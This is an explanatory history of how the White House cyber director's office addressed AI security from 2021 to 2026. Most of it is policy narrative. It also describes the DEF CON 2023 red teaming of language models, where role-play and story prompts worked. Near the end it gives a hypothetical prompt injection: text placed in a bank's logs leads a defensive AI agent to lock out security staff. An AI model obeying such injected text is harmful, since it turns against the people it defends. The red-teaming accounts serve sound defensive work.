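# The US Office of the National Cyber Director on AI security, 2021 to 2026

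## What the office is, and how it spoke of AI under Chris Inglis (2021 to early 2023)

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is a small White House office that advises the US president on cybersecurity and coordinates cyber policy across the federal government. Congress created it in a defense law that took effect on 1 January 2021. Since 2023 its leaders have often spoken about artificial intelligence, as both a possible target and a possible tool for attackers. Under the first director, Chris Inglis, the office hardly mentioned AI, but he made an argument about software in general that his successors later applied to it.

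### Why Congress created the office

Before the office existed, George W. Bush designated a White House cyber coordinator and Barack Obama kept the post, as Frazier (2026) recounts in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*. John Bolton, then Donald Trump's national security adviser, abolished it in 2018. The need for coordination remained because the FBI, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy and several others each hold part of the country's cyber defense, and none of them can tell the rest what to do.

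Congress had meanwhile set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to devise a national cyber policy. It had four members of Congress, four executive branch officials and six people from the private sector. The commission published its report on 11 March 2020 with 82 recommendations, according to its members' testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee. One was to create a National Cyber Director inside the White House. The commission told the House Oversight Committee that four administrations had spent twenty years looking for a way to coordinate cyber strategy at the national level. Representative Jim Langevin, a commissioner, told Federal News Network that the new job would resemble the old coordinator's but with "more teeth", meaning authority over policy and budgets. Inglis, who later took the job, was also a member of the commission that recommended it.

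### What the director can and cannot do

The director's formal powers are fairly limited. Under the U.S. Code's section on the *National Cyber Director*, the president appoints the director and the Senate confirms the appointment. The director is the president's "principal advisor" on coordinating cybersecurity policy, advises on the national cyber strategy, and leads the coordination of its implementation. The director also coordinates federal planning for major cyberattacks and reports to Congress every year. The director reviews agencies' proposed cybersecurity spending and tells agency heads whether it fits the strategy, but this review is advisory, and the statute gives the director no veto.

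The law also leaves every other agency's authority unchanged. The director may not direct a criminal investigation, a military operation or an intelligence activity. The law does not give the office power to regulate companies. The director may issue rules, but only those needed for the office's own functions, which are to advise and coordinate. The office runs no networks other than its own and tests no AI models.

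The office has to do such work through other agencies, two of which matter most here. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security since 2018, helps defend federal civilian networks and critical infrastructure (the power, water, finance and hospital systems whose failure would harm the whole country). The AI Safety Institute tests AI models. The Commerce Department set it up after Inglis left and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

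Frazier reports that John Costello and Mark Montgomery argued at the outset that the law gave the director many functions but few powers that the president did not already hold, so the role would depend on the director's closeness to the president. Senator Angus King, who co-chaired the commission, described the post in grander terms. Introducing Inglis on 10 June 2021 at the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' hearing, *Nominations of Robin Carnahan, Jen Easterly, and John C. Inglis* (2022), he compared the director to the Secretary of Defense and the head of CISA to the head of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Unlike the Secretary of Defense, Inglis had no department to command. He told the House that November that his office expected to have 25 people by the end of the year and still had no appropriation from Congress.

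Inglis said at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, on 28 October 2021 that the office would grow to perhaps 75 or 80 people and was "too small to actually do all that work ourselves". One remedy was to share staff. According to CSIS's transcript, *A Conversation with Chris Inglis and Anne Neuberger*, Chris DeRusha became a deputy national cyber director while remaining the government's chief information security officer. Anne Neuberger, the other speaker, was a rival source of influence over cyber policy. Neuberger was deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technologies and worked from the National Security Council (NSC), the president's main forum for security policy.

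The Senate has confirmed three directors. Kemba Walden served as acting director after Inglis left.

| Name | Status | In office |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Inglis | Confirmed | June 2021 to February 2023 |
| Kemba Walden | Acting | February to November 2023 |
| Harry Coker | Confirmed | December 2023 to January 2025 |
| Sean Cairncross | Confirmed | From August 2025 |

### Inglis's argument: move the burden

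Inglis came to the post after a long career in government that included a term as deputy director of the National Security Agency. Within months, the office set out the argument that defined his tenure in a strategic intent statement released on 28 October 2021 (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2021). It wrote that responsibility for cyber risk had shifted down to individuals, small businesses and local governments, and that one person who fell for a fraudulent email could endanger services for millions. People were usually advised to use better passwords and click more carefully, habits the office called "personally laudable, but systemically inadequate". It compared them to households cutting their carbon footprints, which is good but does not solve climate change.

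Six days later, on 3 November, Inglis (2021) restated the claim to the House Committee on Homeland Security as a call for a "modern social contract" for cyberspace. In *Testimony of the National Cyber Director*, he said the firms that operate and secure information systems should take on more of the burden. Working out how and where to move that burden would be one of the office's "preeminent objectives", but at this stage he had not set out a mechanism for doing so.

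The fullest statement is *The Cyber Social Contract*, an essay that Inglis and Harry Krejsa, an adviser at the office, published in Foreign Affairs on 21 February 2022. It opens with the 2021 ransomware attack on the largest fuel pipeline in the United States, which shut the line and caused shortages along the East Coast. The security firm Mandiant traced the attack to what was probably a single compromised password. Inglis and Krejsa concluded that a system in which one password can do this is badly built, and that the people who design and run such systems had for decades pushed risk onto users who could not manage it. They argued that governments and large firms should take on some of that burden.

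They cited the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, the Clean Air Act of 1963 and the airline safety reforms of the 1990s as precedents, in a passage that Schneier (2022) quoted in *A New Cybersecurity "Social Contract"*. The first two are laws that bind companies, which suggests that the plan relied on more than goodwill. The Washington Times (2022) quoted their line that "market forces alone are insufficient" and reported that the plan involved new government standards. Larry Clinton, writing for the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, applauded the general idea, arguing that two decades of awareness programs and information sharing had not stopped things getting worse.

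Inglis explained most clearly how much compulsion he wanted in a second conversation with Neuberger, on 27 October 2022, which CSIS published under the same title. He used cars as his example. Some manufacturers add safety features because they think it right, and competition takes the industry further, as when Volvo crashed its cars into walls and advertised the results. Inglis said somebody has to specify the features that neither conscience nor competition will supply, and that the government should use "the lightest possible touch" in doing so, "but no lighter". He thought a buyer of cloud computing should get security as part of the product, the way a buyer of a car gets a seat belt. Users would still have duties, as drivers do, but they could not be "the first and last line of defense".

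This principle is usually called secure by design, meaning that a product's maker builds in security from the start instead of leaving it to the user. Inglis preferred "resilience by design", which is slightly broader because it also covers catching an intruder early once prevention has failed.

### The strategy of March 2023

Inglis stepped down in February 2023, as The Record noted in *Former US Cyber Director Inglis on Israel, Russia and ONCD's future* (2023). The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023), published on 2 March, carried the argument into policy. A team from many agencies developed this presidential document, so it is not in Inglis's own words or the work of his office alone, but it clearly resembles his argument. The first of its two "fundamental shifts" is to rebalance the responsibility to defend cyberspace away from end users and toward the "most capable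 and best-positioned actors".

The strategy supported this with two proposals. For critical infrastructure, the administration wanted mandatory security requirements, because voluntary ones had produced uneven results. It also wanted to make software makers liable for defects in their products. The White House argued that makers with market power can disclaim all responsibility for defects by contract, and so have little reason to test a product properly before release. The administration therefore promised to work with Congress on a law that would stop such makers from disclaiming all liability and set higher standards of care for software in certain high-risk uses.

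The White House acknowledged that even the most advanced security programs "cannot prevent all vulnerabilities". To address the objection that companies would stop making software if they had to pay for every bug, it proposed a safe harbor, a legal shield for companies that develop and maintain their products securely. The test would draw on existing good practice, such as the Secure Software Development Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A company would be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, not simply because its software had a flaw.

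Software liability required Congress to pass a law. For critical infrastructure, the administration could start with agencies' existing powers, and it planned to go to Congress only where those fell short. The office's job was to coordinate the strategy's implementation under the oversight of NSC staff, who would also lead wherever new policy was needed.

### Who pays for a flaw

Log4j is a free piece of software that records what a program does, and many commercial products contain it. A serious flaw in it became public in December 2021. Weeks earlier, at the first CSIS event, Neuberger had complained of open-source components "that really nobody is accountable for the security of". According to the White House, the response to the flaw was the largest in the history of cyber incidents. Inglis thought the response had gone very well but did not consider it a model, and said in 2022 that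 if every response went that well, "we'd just lose more slowly".

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a vendor sells a scheduling program containing Log4j to 1,000 hospitals. Each hospital spends $20,000 finding and fixing the flaw, for a total of $20 million. Intruders reach ten hospitals before the flaw is fixed and do $2 million of damage at each, adding another $20 million. The vendor could have halved the $40 million total by spending $1 million to keep a list of the program's components and ship a fix quickly.

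Under the old arrangement, the vendor has little reason to spend the $1 million. Its contract disclaims liability, so the $20 million in losses it could prevent would fall on others. The hospitals lose $40,000 each on average, and the ten unlucky ones lose far more.

Under the proposed arrangement, a vendor that skipped those precautions could owe its customers for the avoidable $20 million, so spending $1 million on the precautions would be cheaper. The vendor would probably add that to its price, at $1,000 a hospital. The hospitals would still bear the other $20 million, because a careful vendor would be inside the safe harbor and nobody outside the Log4j project could reasonably have been expected to know of the flaw before it became public. Each hospital's total cost would fall from $40,000 to $21,000. The volunteers who wrote Log4j would owe nothing in either case, because the White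 House expressly wanted to spare open-source developers whose components end up in others' commercial products.

The proposal was narrower than the phrase "software liability" suggests. It would have made software makers liable for losses caused by their carelessness, while losses from bad luck stayed with whoever suffered them. Much would have depended on where a court or regulator drew the line between the two, which the strategy left for later.

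### What Inglis said about AI

While in office, Inglis said very little about AI. The term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the strategic intent statement of October 2021 or the House testimony of November 2021, and Inglis never used it in an hour-long conversation at CSIS in October 2022. Neuberger used it there once, in passing, about a navigation app, and the host, James Lewis, used it once about a drone that uses AI to follow whatever its owner taps on a phone. Inglis later mentioned the drone to make a point about supply chains, remarking that it must contain a good many microprocessors. A director sets out priorities in statements and appearances like these, and AI was not among the priorities Inglis named. These are only three texts from a busy tenure, however, and Inglis may well have discussed AI elsewhere.

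The strategy contains only slightly more about AI. The phrase "artificial intelligence" appears five times in its 35 pages. One is in the name of an existing government initiative, and three are in passages about research and investment, where AI appears alongside quantum computing or microelectronics. Only the fifth describes a danger. The White House wrote that AI systems "can act in ways unexpected to even their own creators" and that their spread was adding complexity and risk to important technology. None of the strategy's 27 objectives concerns AI, though connected household devices, quantum-resistant encryption, clean energy and digital identity each have one.

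Timing is a better excuse for the office's silence on AI than the law, which requires the director to advise on emerging technology that may "enhance, augment, or degrade" the country's cybersecurity. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, less than three months before Inglis left, and until then few people in Washington treated language models as an urgent security matter. The liability proposal covers "software products and services", which include chatbots. It is harder to say what reasonable precautions would mean for a system that can behave in ways its makers don't expect, and the strategy doesn't address this.

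Inglis took up the subject of AI as a private citizen after leaving office. In an interview for a podcast from CAFE, a media company, Inglis discussed the use of AI in cyberattacks, the race between the United States, China and Russia, and the "black box problem", the difficulty of seeing how an AI system arrives at its output. Nextgov's *Government should set an example for the private sector in cybersecurity* (2023) reports that in October 2023 Inglis favored lighter, more flexible regulation of both AI and cybersecurity, and closer partnerships with private companies. That fits the "lightest possible touch" of the year before.

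## Kemba Walden and Harry Coker: asking AI developers to build security in (2023 to January 2025)

Kemba Walden became acting director in February 2023. She was a lawyer who had spent a decade at the Department of Homeland Security and then worked in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit. Her first job was to explain a national strategy that hardly mentioned AI, but Congress asked her about AI almost immediately.

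### Walden's three parts of AI

On 23 March 2023, three weeks after the strategy came out, Walden testified at the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's hearing, *Unpacking the White House National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023). Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the session, asked her where AI fit in. Walden divided AI security into three parts: the data that feeds a system, the computing power that runs it, and the algorithms. For data, she mentioned encryption and ways of analyzing data without decrypting it. For computing power, she mentioned the government's work on quantum computing and on the supply chain for chips. For algorithms, she asked "how do we think about that?" and proposed no specific measure.

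The first two answers mostly described things the government was already doing for other reasons. Walden had only a question about algorithms, where AI differs most from other software, which is perhaps understandable for March 2023.

Walden gave a fuller answer in June at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington, which the Potomac Officers Club's *ONCD's Kemba Walden Says National Cyber Strategy Could Curb Generative AI Risks* dates to 7 June. She said that the strategy was meant "to be agnostic to emerging technologies". According to Nextgov's *White House cyber strategy can help mitigate AI dangers, official says* (2023), she thought that secure by design could also improve the algorithms inside an AI system, and that the strategy's data protections would help because AI systems learn from data.

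This was a reasonable defense of the strategy's near silence on AI, up to a point. A stolen password is the same problem whether or not the server runs a language model. But programmers can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by rewriting the faulty lines, whereas a language model can misbehave even when all the code around it works as intended, because its behavior comes from training. Telling AI developers to build security in doesn't specify what they should build.

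### The red teaming at DEF CON

In August 2023, thousands of people looked for ways to make language models fail at DEF CON, a large annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. They were taking part in a public red teaming exercise, which means they tested the systems by attacking them with permission. AI Village, a group that had run AI events at the conference since 2018, organized the exercise with two outside organizations, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence.

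Axios' *Codebook* (2023) described the plan on 11 August, as the conference began. The organizers expected about 3,500 people, each with 50 minutes at one of 156 terminals on a closed network. The companies taking part included Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Each person got a random model and a list of challenges, which ranged from tricking it with hostile prompts to finding contradictions or false statements in its answers. The organizers also provided a sheet of known hacking prompts and a local copy of Wikipedia for checking facts. Much of the contest concerned what they called "embedded harms", flaws that appear in ordinary use.

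Turnout was lower than the organizers had hoped. In their 2024 transparency report, they counted 2,244 participants, eight models and more than 17,000 conversations. Successful tactics included asking a model to play a role or write a story. Such requests are hard to tell apart from innocent ones, which makes it difficult to secure a model the way one secures a server, by recognizing hostile input and blocking it.

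The White House helped through a different office, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science advisers. Mislove (2023), an OSTP official, wrote in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* that OSTP had given the organizers technical help with the design, and did not mention ONCD. A Defense Department team built a beginners' web application for the event, according to the Defense Digital Service's *DDS x AI Village for DEF CON 31*.

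Walden spoke on stage in Las Vegas with DEF CON's founder, Jeff Moss, on 11 August. According to *Walden emphasizes 'thoughtful' regulation, amplifies federal message on cyber workforce building* (Mitchell, 2023), she called regulation "another tool", to use flexibly and together with the industries it affects, and spoke at length to promote cyber careers. The statements the White House archived from her office that week concern cyber jobs and open-source software. No remarks by her about generative AI at the conference have turned up, though she may well have made some. No evidence has turned up that ONCD helped run the red teaming either.

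Four weeks later, a Democratic and a Republican senator asked her for specifics that "agnostic to emerging technologies" had not provided. Hickenlooper and Tillis (2023) asked what developers could do while training, testing and deploying a model to stop it from helping attackers. They also asked how ONCD was tracking AI-enabled attacks by foreign governments and criminals, whether freely available language models had already led to more cybercrime, and whether the strategy needed changes to keep up.

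### "Back to the Building Blocks"

Walden left in November 2023. Drenan Dudley filled in for a few weeks until the Senate confirmed Harry Coker, a retired naval officer who had held senior posts at the CIA and the National Security Agency. On 26 February 2024 his office published "Back to the Building Blocks", a technical report on memory-safety vulnerabilities, a type of software flaw that long predates chatbots.

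A program keeps its data in the computer's memory, which works like a long row of numbered slots. Suppose a programmer sets aside 16 slots for a user's name. C, an old and still very common language, doesn't automatically check that the name fits. If somebody sends 40 characters, the last 24 spill into the neighboring slots and overwrite whatever the program kept there, which might include the address of its next instruction. An attacker who chooses those 24 characters carefully can put in a different address and take over the program.

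Reading too far can be just as harmful. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 was in software that encrypts web traffic. An attacker could send a computer a message of a few characters, say it was about 64,000 characters long and ask for it back. The computer did not check the length, so it returned the message along with tens of thousands of characters stored next to it in memory, sometimes including passwords or encryption keys. A program can also keep using slots it has already given up, which may by then hold something else.

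Memory-safe languages make these checks automatically. Java and Python check each access while the program runs, and they free memory only when nothing in the program can still reach it. Rust does some of the checking before the program runs. Its compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, rejects ordinary code that might use memory after freeing it. In a memory-safe language, the 40-character name would cause an error and might stop the program, but the attacker would not get control of it.

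In the White House's announcement (2024), Anjana Rajan, the assistant director for technology security, traced five notorious incidents to memory flaws, from the Morris worm of 1988 to the Blastpass exploit of 2023. The report called on makers of software and hardware to adopt memory-safe languages, except in "distinct situations" where that may not be feasible. It also called on researchers to find better ways to measure software's security before release, which the White House's fact sheet, *ONCD Rallies Industry, Academia, and Civil Society to Join Effort* (2024), described as one of the hardest open research problems. SoS-VO's *Back to the Building Blocks* lists two further remedies from the report: chips with built-in memory protection, and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification.

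These were requests, and a company that ignored them faced no penalty. Gates, in *More than Memory Safe for Medical Devices*, called the report "aspirational, not operational" and so limited in scope as to be mostly irrelevant. That seems too harsh, since Coker later said that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had announced about $250 million for technical work in line with the report. But old code is an obstacle. *Bringing Rust to Safety-Critical Systems in Space* (2024) concludes that replacing all the old C code in spacecraft is not feasible, and recommends a gradual move to Rust, perhaps starting with the most error-prone parts.

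Neither the announcement nor the fact sheet mentions AI. The advice still applies to AI companies because their models run on servers with conventional software, and a memory flaw in that software could let an intruder steal the model or its users' data. But the advice would not address the failures that people looked for at DEF CON. Rewriting the surrounding software in Rust would not stop a model from following a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, because a memory flaw does not cause that behavior.

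### The posture report of May 2024

The *2024 Report on the Cybersecurity Posture of the United States*, published on 7 May 2024, contains ONCD's longest statement on AI in these two years. It was the first of the director's required reports to Congress, and it lists AI among the five trends that changed cybersecurity in 2023, along with threats to critical infrastructure, ransomware, attacks through suppliers, and commercial spyware.

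Most of the discussion is about how AI could help. Defenders had long used machine learning to filter email and identify malicious software. ONCD expected newer tools to help them spot unusual network traffic and do more with too few workers. It also thought AI could find flaws in new code and suggest fixes, and might later rewrite existing programs in the memory-safe languages that "Back to the Building Blocks" promotes. The office judged that language models could not yet write commercially useful secure code without human help.

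When ONCD discussed attackers, it wrote mainly about persuasion. Language models could produce convincing text, images, audio and video quickly and cheaply, which would help people with little money or skill run influence operations and phishing campaigns (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords). ONCD also warned of threats to privacy, and of surveillance and censorship by authoritarian governments. It did not discuss attackers using AI to find flaws in software, although it expected defenders to do so. This was an odd gap even in early 2024, because attackers can use the same tools to find flaws.

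In the one sentence about developers, ONCD saw "an opportunity to ensure" that data, computing and algorithms, the same three parts Walden had named a year earlier, come with safeguards against misuse. It did not say who should ensure this, or how. None of the 36 initiatives due by mid-2024 in the strategy's implementation plan has AI in its title. AI is also absent from the efforts ONCD picked out for special attention in the coming year, though quantum-resistant encryption is included.

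### Coker on AI

Coker said less about AI than his office had written. *Remarks* (Coker, 2024), the prepared text of his speech at DEF CON on 10 August 2024, covers memory safety, open-source software and liability but does not mention AI. He told the hackers that the problems might look easy to them, "but the President can't issue an order and solve them".

At the same conference, Jen Easterly, the director of CISA, and Anne Neuberger of the National Security Council both endorsed using AI to hunt for vulnerabilities (Mitchell, 2024, *Top U.S. cyber officials embrace AI for hunting system vulnerabilities*). Neuberger's job already covered emerging technologies as well as cybersecurity, so a national cyber director had less room, and perhaps less reason, to lead on AI.

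Coker (2025) compared cybersecurity to fire safety in *Remarks*, his farewell speech at the Foundation for the Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, on 7 January 2025. He said a city needs building codes that people follow as well as firefighters. He went through the problems his office had taken the lead on: memory safety, internet routing, software liability, overlapping regulations and the shortage of cyber workers. He mentioned AI once, alongside quantum computing, as an example of hard problems that would need partnerships.

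Two speeches are a small sample. The White House archive lists other Coker speeches from his last months in office, on subjects including schools and regulation. None has AI in its title, but he may have said more about it in some of them.

### Who got the work on AI

Biden issued his main order on AI, Executive Order 14110, in October 2023, while Walden was still acting director. In the posture report, the Office of the National Cyber Director highlighted several of the order's cybersecurity provisions, none of which gave the office a task. The order set up a program to build AI tools that find and fix flaws in critical software. It told the Department of Homeland Security to create an AI Safety and Security Board and to write safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure. It also required developers of certain AI models to tell the Commerce Department how well they could defend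 themselves against sophisticated attackers, though this requirement did not itself set a standard of protection.

The order assigned CISA's work through its parent department. It required agencies to assess the risks of AI in the sectors they oversee, with CISA's director helping on risks that cut across sectors. It also directed NIST, the standards agency, to write guidelines for testing AI models. It did not mention the AI Safety Institute, which Commerce announced days later as part of NIST.

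CISA also spoke for the United States abroad. In November 2023, agencies from 18 countries endorsed guidelines for designing, developing, deploying and maintaining AI systems securely. Easterly made the American case for them in an interview reported in Fox News' *US cybersecurity official urges safeguards artificial intelligence threats moving too fast*. She said people had come to accept products that arrive full of flaws for customers to patch, and "we can't live in that world with AI". Inglis and Walden had made the same argument, but Easterly applied it to AI developers more bluntly than either had in office.

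Biden signed a second relevant order, Executive Order 14144 on cybersecurity, on 16 January 2025, four days before he left office. Its section on AI assigned the Energy Department a pilot project on defending energy infrastructure with AI, and directed the Pentagon to start a program to use advanced models for cyber defense. It also directed several agencies to favor research on the security of AI-written code and on designing secure AI systems. The Pentagon, Homeland Security and the intelligence director were to handle flaws in AI software through the processes they already used for other vulnerabilities. The section assigned nothing to ONCD and did not name CISA or the AI Safety Institute.

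Both directors praised CISA, though they were speaking about cybersecurity in general. Walden told the House that ONCD was "not an operational office" and described CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which companies and officials share information and plan together, as one model for working with industry. Coker also praised the collaborative, as well as CISA's warnings to organizations about imminent ransomware attacks.

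No statement has turned up from Walden or Coker about working with the AI Safety Institute. Walden had little chance to make one, since she left about two weeks after Commerce announced the institute. Coker's tenure overlapped with the institute's work for more than a year.

### Objections: too weak, or too heavy

Some critics of the office's approach thought that asking companies to behave well would not work. At the March 2023 hearing, Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, argued that if the government does not hold careless firms accountable, it puts careful ones at a disadvantage, because they spend time on security while their rivals sell their products.

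Coker more or less agreed. In his farewell speech, he said that after the 2021 attack on the Colonial fuel pipeline, a "voluntary-only approach was clearly not sufficient", and the Transportation Security Administration imposed requirements on pipelines. He also counted it as progress that more than 260 technology companies had signed CISA's voluntary Secure by Design pledge. The two positions are compatible if the pledge is a first step, or if software failures matter less than pipeline failures. He did not say which he had in mind, or whether voluntary measures were enough for AI developers.

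Mace, by contrast, worried that too much regulation could stifle innovation. A Republican colleague, Nick Langworthy, objected that the strategy treated all cloud services alike, regardless of risk. Walden replied that cloud companies had acknowledged the need for minimum requirements. Her broader answer was harmonization, which means making different agencies' rules fit together so that companies spend more of their money on security and less on paperwork. Her office asked for public comment on this in July 2023, according to the White House archive. Coker later reported one respondent's claim that chief information security officers spend 30 to 50 percent of their time on compliance, though that respondent had an interest in lighter rules. ONCD worked with Congress on a bill to bring the regulators together, but it had not become law when Coker left.

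Liability raised the same worry more sharply, especially for open-source developers. A European proposal would make them liable for flaws in commercial products, and Brian Fox, a software executive, had called it a "death-knell" for open source in Europe (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Walden wanted liability to fall on the "final assemblers" of software, the companies that put the parts together and sell the result. That answers Fox's objection fairly well, but a small company that assembles and sells software would still have to pay for the extra care.

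It is also harder to apply to AI. One company may train a model, a second adapt it, and a third build it into a product for hospitals. The third is the final assembler, yet it may know the least about how the model behaves and be least able to change it. Neither Walden nor Coker seems to have addressed this case in public. Coker's office held a forum of legal researchers on liability and drew up a range of possible policies, which he described in January 2025 as ready for the incoming administration and Congress to consider.

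## Sean Cairncross's first months: security as a help to innovation (2025 to March 2026)

Harry Coker left his successor a set of options on software liability, but the Senate did not confirm that successor, Sean Cairncross, until August 2025. By then Donald Trump had withdrawn much of what Joe Biden had ordered on AI security. Cairncross said little about AI at first, but by March 2026 he was arguing that security would help American AI spread and so need not slow it down.

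### What Trump withdrew

Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the notes to the U.S. Code. That ended the requirement that developers of certain models tell the Commerce Department how well they could withstand sophisticated attackers. Three days later, in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In Cybersecurity Dive's summary, he argued that Biden's measures hindered innovation and focused too much on social harms such as misinformation and bias.

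Trump kept part of Biden's second order, on cybersecurity. He rewrote its section on AI on 6 June 2025, in the White House's *Sustaining Select Efforts to Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*, dropping the energy pilot project, the Pentagon program and the push for research on secure AI. He kept the instruction that agencies handle flaws in AI software through their existing processes, and added ONCD to the White House offices they should coordinate with.

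A White House fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Reprioritizes Cybersecurity Efforts to Protect America* (2025), describes this as a turn toward managing vulnerabilities "rather than censorship". The deleted items concerned the power grid, military defense and the security of code, so it is unclear what censorship the White House meant.

Trump also removed requirements that companies selling software to the government attest to their security practices, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted. The White House called the requirements "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put checklists ahead of real spending on security. But Trump kept the Secure Software Development Framework, NIST's advice on developing secure software, and ordered an update to it.

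The AI Safety Institute became CAISI the same year, dropping "safety" from its name but continuing its security work. Trump tasked the center with helping leading American developers protect themselves against malicious hackers and other security risks, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*.

### An information sharing group for AI

That task came from the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, which Trump released in July. The plan also proposed an information sharing group for AI, through which companies and government would exchange warnings about threats. For example, if a developer noticed a customer using its model to probe the login pages of water utilities, it could share the details with rival developers and the government. The other developers would look for the same customer on their own systems, and the government could warn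 the utilities.

The Department of Homeland Security was to lead the group, in collaboration with CAISI and ONCD. The plan's passages on cybersecurity gave ONCD one other supporting role, helping to encourage the sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities. A separate passage promoted "secure-by-design" AI, mainly for systems the government relies on, and assigned its tasks to the Pentagon, NIST and intelligence officials, but none to ONCD.

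The group was still being planned six months later. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said on 3 February 2026 that a "pre-decisional memo" was moving through the government and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He did not want to duplicate what private groups already did. IT-ISAC, one of those groups, had objected on the same ground in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Most such groups serve a single sector, such as water or health care, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that this would be the first for a technology. A dedicated group makes sense if AI threats are similar across sectors, but a hospital may prefer to get all its warnings from one place.

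A 2015 law protects companies from liability when they share information about threats, but it has repeatedly lapsed and been temporarily renewed (Goodwin, 2026). A developer's lawyers might reasonably hesitate to approve joining a new group while that protection is uncertain. At his confirmation hearing, Cairncross promised to work for the law's renewal, and he pressed for it again in September 2025.

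### Cairncross's first speeches

Cairncross came from law, compliance and Republican politics. He had been chief operating officer of the Republican National Committee, an adviser to the White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, and head of the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a foreign aid agency. He acknowledged to senators that he had no technical background in cybersecurity.

In June 2025, Cairncross set out four priorities in *Opening Statement for the Nomination of Sean Cairncross*, which did not mention AI. He wanted the office to pursue a few achievable goals, treat cyber defense as a national security issue as well as a technical one, reduce the regulatory burden, and work closely with the National Security Council and CISA.

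Cairncross also did not mention AI at his hearing on 5 June. Only Senator Elissa Slotkin brought it up, according to the transcript, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Nomination of Hon. Sean Cairncross, Robert Law, James Percival, Kevin Rhodes* (2025). She said AI was making attacks "much more smart, much more capable" and asked how he could justify a cut of nearly $500 million to cybersecurity. He replied that most cyber defense falls on the private sector, and did not address AI. Nearly all his answers returned to the need for more offensive operations, according to The Record's *Trump's national cyber director nominee grilled about his resume, proposed spending cuts* (2025). He shared the 73-minute hearing with four other nominees, and he may have discussed AI in his answers to written questions.

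His first major policy speech, at the Billington CyberSecurity Summit in Washington on 9 September 2025, was much the same. The Record's report on it, *New cyber director Cairncross calls on industry to help put 'America First'* (2025), does not mention AI. Cairncross said that industry must "uphold standards like security and privacy by design" and that government must cut the burden of compliance. He also wanted to "shift the burden of risk in cyberspace from Americans to them", meaning foreign adversaries. Chris Inglis had also wanted to shift the burden, but from users to the companies that make and run their systems.

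### The AI security framework

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool to attack about 30 organizations, with the AI carrying out 80 to 90 percent of the operation. Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) wrote to Cairncross on 2 December to ask when Anthropic had reported the attacks to ONCD or the agencies it coordinates with, whether the office knew of similar cases, and how it would work with AI companies to limit such attacks.

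Cairncross spoke about AI at some length on 3 February 2026, at a conference of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group. He announced that ONCD was writing an AI security policy framework "hand-in-glove" with the White House science office, but gave no date, according to Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework*. The framework was meant to ensure that "security is not viewed as a friction point for innovation" and that developers build it into AI systems from the beginning. As a warning, he cited the internet, which was optimized for commerce, communication and ease of use, so that people had been "reverse engineering" security into it ever since.

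ONCD does not appear to have published the framework. At the start of December 2026, the office's news page on the White House site listed only Cairncross's confirmation and the national cyber strategy. A June fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not include the framework in its list of the administration's steps on AI up to then. The White House released a separate legislative framework on AI in March, which law.co.il's *Trump Administration Releases New National Cybersecurity Strategy and AI Policy* (2026) covers. Some of ONCD's work may have ended up in the 2026 executive order on AI, since the office reportedly led much of the drafting, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*.

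On 19 February, Alexandra Seymour, a policy official at ONCD, said the administration wanted companies and agencies to quickly adopt AI tools for defense without "inadvertently making themselves more vulnerable by widening the attack surface", according to CyberScoop's *ONCD official says Trump administration aims to bolster AI use for defense* (2026). The attack surface is all the points where an intruder could try to get in.

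A defensive tool can easily give attackers another way in. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent read its servers' logs and lock suspicious accounts. Outsiders can add text to some of those logs, for instance by typing a sentence into the username box of a login page. If the agent treats that sentence as an instruction, an attacker could get it to lock out the bank's security staff.

Officials from ONCD and other agencies discussed such risks with technology companies on 11 March, at a meeting convened by the White House budget office. The White House (2026) summary lists manipulation of models and corrupted data among the new vulnerabilities, and recommends testing, red teaming and continuous monitoring. It also warns that agencies' basic security is still uneven, which limits how much AI tools can help them.

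### The strategy of March 2026

Trump released his national cyber strategy on 6 March. ONCD had been developing it, but it is a presidential document, like the 2023 strategy. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) is seven pages long, including two without text, and mentions AI eleven times, more than twice as often as the much longer 2023 strategy.

Most of the commitments concern using AI. The administration promised to adopt AI-powered tools to defend federal networks, use such tools to "detect, divert, and deceive" attackers, and promote AI agents for defending networks and disrupting adversaries. To protect AI itself, it promised to secure "the AI technology stack", including data centers, and the data and models behind American leadership in AI. It also said it would expose foreign AI platforms that censor or spy on their users, and outcompete rivals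 who sell "low cost" AI with censorship and surveillance built in.

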